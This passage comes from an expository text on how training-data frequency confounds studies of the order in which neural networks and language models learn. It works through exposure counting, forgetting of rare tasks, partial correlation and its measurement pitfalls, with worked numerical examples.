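Matching leaves the text unchanged and compares only items with similar counts. The difficulty is deciding what to count. Picozzi built artificial languages whose facts were identical except for the kind of evidence the text gave for them, which was assigned at random. Short sequences of words were enough to tell the right answer from the wrong one for "shallow" facts, but they gave no hint for "deep" facts, so a model had to use a longer context.

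Among the facts learned earliest, the deep ones took about 4.3 times as many training steps as the shallow ones. In further tests with three transformer designs and two other artificial languages, the deep facts took 1.75 to 2.86 times as many. Because the assignment was random, the facts themselves cannot have caused the delay. Matching real facts only by how often the answer appears in the text could therefore still leave large differences in learning time, caused by the kind of evidence the text provides.

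#### Counting exposures

Researchers can also measure learning time in exposures, the number of relevant examples the network has trained on, instead of in steps. If learning time is difficulty divided by frequency, multiplying it by frequency leaves only difficulty. For the two example patterns, 600 steps at a frequency of 10 per cent become 60 exposures, and 2,000 steps at 1 per cent become 20. These numbers match the two difficulties, so the easier pattern now comes first.

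But the spacing of exposures also matters. Huang and colleagues inserted their comparison task at a constant overall frequency while varying the gaps, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Models learned the task less well when the gaps were long. In small networks, training on common tasks overwrote what the network had learned about the rare task before the next examples of it appeared.

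Huang and colleagues calculated how much a network with a single internal unit retains about a rare task while it trains on a common one. After G steps on the common task, the unit retains about e^(−2ηG) of what it had learned about the rare one, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, it retains 82 per cent after 100 steps and 14 per cent after 1,000. A rare item may therefore need more exposures than a common one of the same difficulty, and a small network may never learn it.

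Counting exposures is also a poor way to compare timing across training runs. In Michaelov and colleagues' study, the Pythia models processed about 2 million tokens per training step, and the other models processed about 0.5 million. If the number of tokens determined the timing, the other models would have needed about four times as many steps to reach each stage. They generally needed fewer, so measuring in tokens instead of steps would have made the two groups' timings less alike. This comparison does not show what determined the timing, because the groups also had different training texts and settings.

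Multiplying learning times by frequency can even create agreement between two networks that had none. Suppose the logarithms of their learning times have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other and to frequency. If we multiply both sets of times by the same frequencies, whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the logarithms of the resulting exposure counts will have a correlation of 0.80. Researchers therefore need to check that learning time falls in proportion to frequency before they count exposures.

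#### Partial correlation

Partial correlation estimates how closely two learning orders would agree among items of equal frequency. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two orders, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with frequency, then

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Suppose the learning orders of two models have a correlation of 0.81. If each order has a correlation of −0.8 with frequency, the partial correlation between them, controlling for frequency, is 0.17/0.36, or 0.47. If each has a correlation of −0.9 with frequency, the partial correlation is zero, so frequency could account for all of the agreement.

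Chang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much shared learning order remains in real language models once frequency is accounted for. Learning times had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of runs. Frequency explained 76.3 per cent of the variance in learning times averaged over all five runs, which implies a correlation of about −0.82 between frequency and the learning times of a single run. The correlation between two runs is then about 0.52 after controlling for frequency, and about 0.50 after controlling for all six text properties. The runs therefore share some learning order that these properties do not explain, but much less than the 0.84 correlation suggests.

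The adjustment removes the full effect of frequency only if frequency is measured accurately. Suppose frequency accounts for the whole correlation of 0.81, but the researchers' counts have a correlation of only 0.9 with the frequencies that matter, perhaps because they counted words when the model was learning phrases. Each learning order then has a correlation of 0.81 with the counts instead of 0.9, and the partial correlation is 0.45 when it should be zero.

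Adjusting for frequency can also overcorrect, because common skills may tend to be easier and the adjustment then removes some of the variation in difficulty. If log frequency and log difficulty correlate at −0.5, it removes a quarter of the variance in log difficulty. A partial correlation can therefore be too high or too low, and it is more convincing alongside an experiment that changes the frequencies.

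### A confound or part of the explanation

Data frequency is a confound for any claim that a learning order reveals something about networks themselves, or that one skill depends on another. Chang and colleagues, for example, found that sudden changes in loss came at about the same point in every run. They argue from this that a model must first reach some necessary state, and that some abilities can be learned only after others.

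The results of Minniti and colleagues on 64 tasks are a reason for caution in inferring that one skill depends on another. The network learned each task abruptly, at a time that depended on the task's frequency, even though no task was built on another. The state a network must reach before a sudden change may therefore be partial progress on the same task that does not yet show in the loss. A better test of dependence would be to make the supposed prerequisite more common while keeping the frequency of the later skill constant. If the later skill then appears earlier, it probably depends on the prerequisite.

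The opposing view is that frequency is a cause of the learning order, so removing it discards part of the explanation. For example, a model learns "the" before "giraffe" because "the" is far more common. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-word prediction task may be the largest influence on the stages a model goes through, and perhaps the decisive one. Models may inevitably learn word frequencies and short sequences first.

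This second view is more useful for forecasting. It doesn't matter to a developer whether a skill usually appears at 100 billion tokens because it is difficult or because it is rare. But such a forecast holds only for similar data. If the developer doubles the share of computer code in the training text, the formula implies that the model will learn coding skills in about half the time. The run would then seem to be ahead of the kind of schedule that Liu and colleagues propose, although the model was no better at learning.

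Hacohen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, which is good evidence that the two designs learn ImageNet photographs in a similar order. It is weaker evidence of a bias common to all networks, because both designs trained on the same photographs, with the same numbers of similar examples. When two designs learn the same data in clearly different orders, the literal frequency of examples cannot be the reason, since it was the same for both.

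Claims about what is inherently easy or hard to learn need the strictest controls. Chang and Bergen compared classes of words after adjusting for how often each word occurred in the models' training text. Their two models that used only the preceding words learned nouns later than verbs and adjectives, whereas English-speaking children learn nouns first. Because of the adjustment, rarity alone cannot explain why the models learned nouns late.

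Nobody can yet make the same adjustment for Liu and colleagues' 91 skills. Skills are harder to count than words because a text can require the same skill in many forms, which is why Huang and colleagues used artificial tasks. Until someone finds a way to count skills, the correlation of 0.86 between models could reflect shared difficulties, shared frequencies or both.
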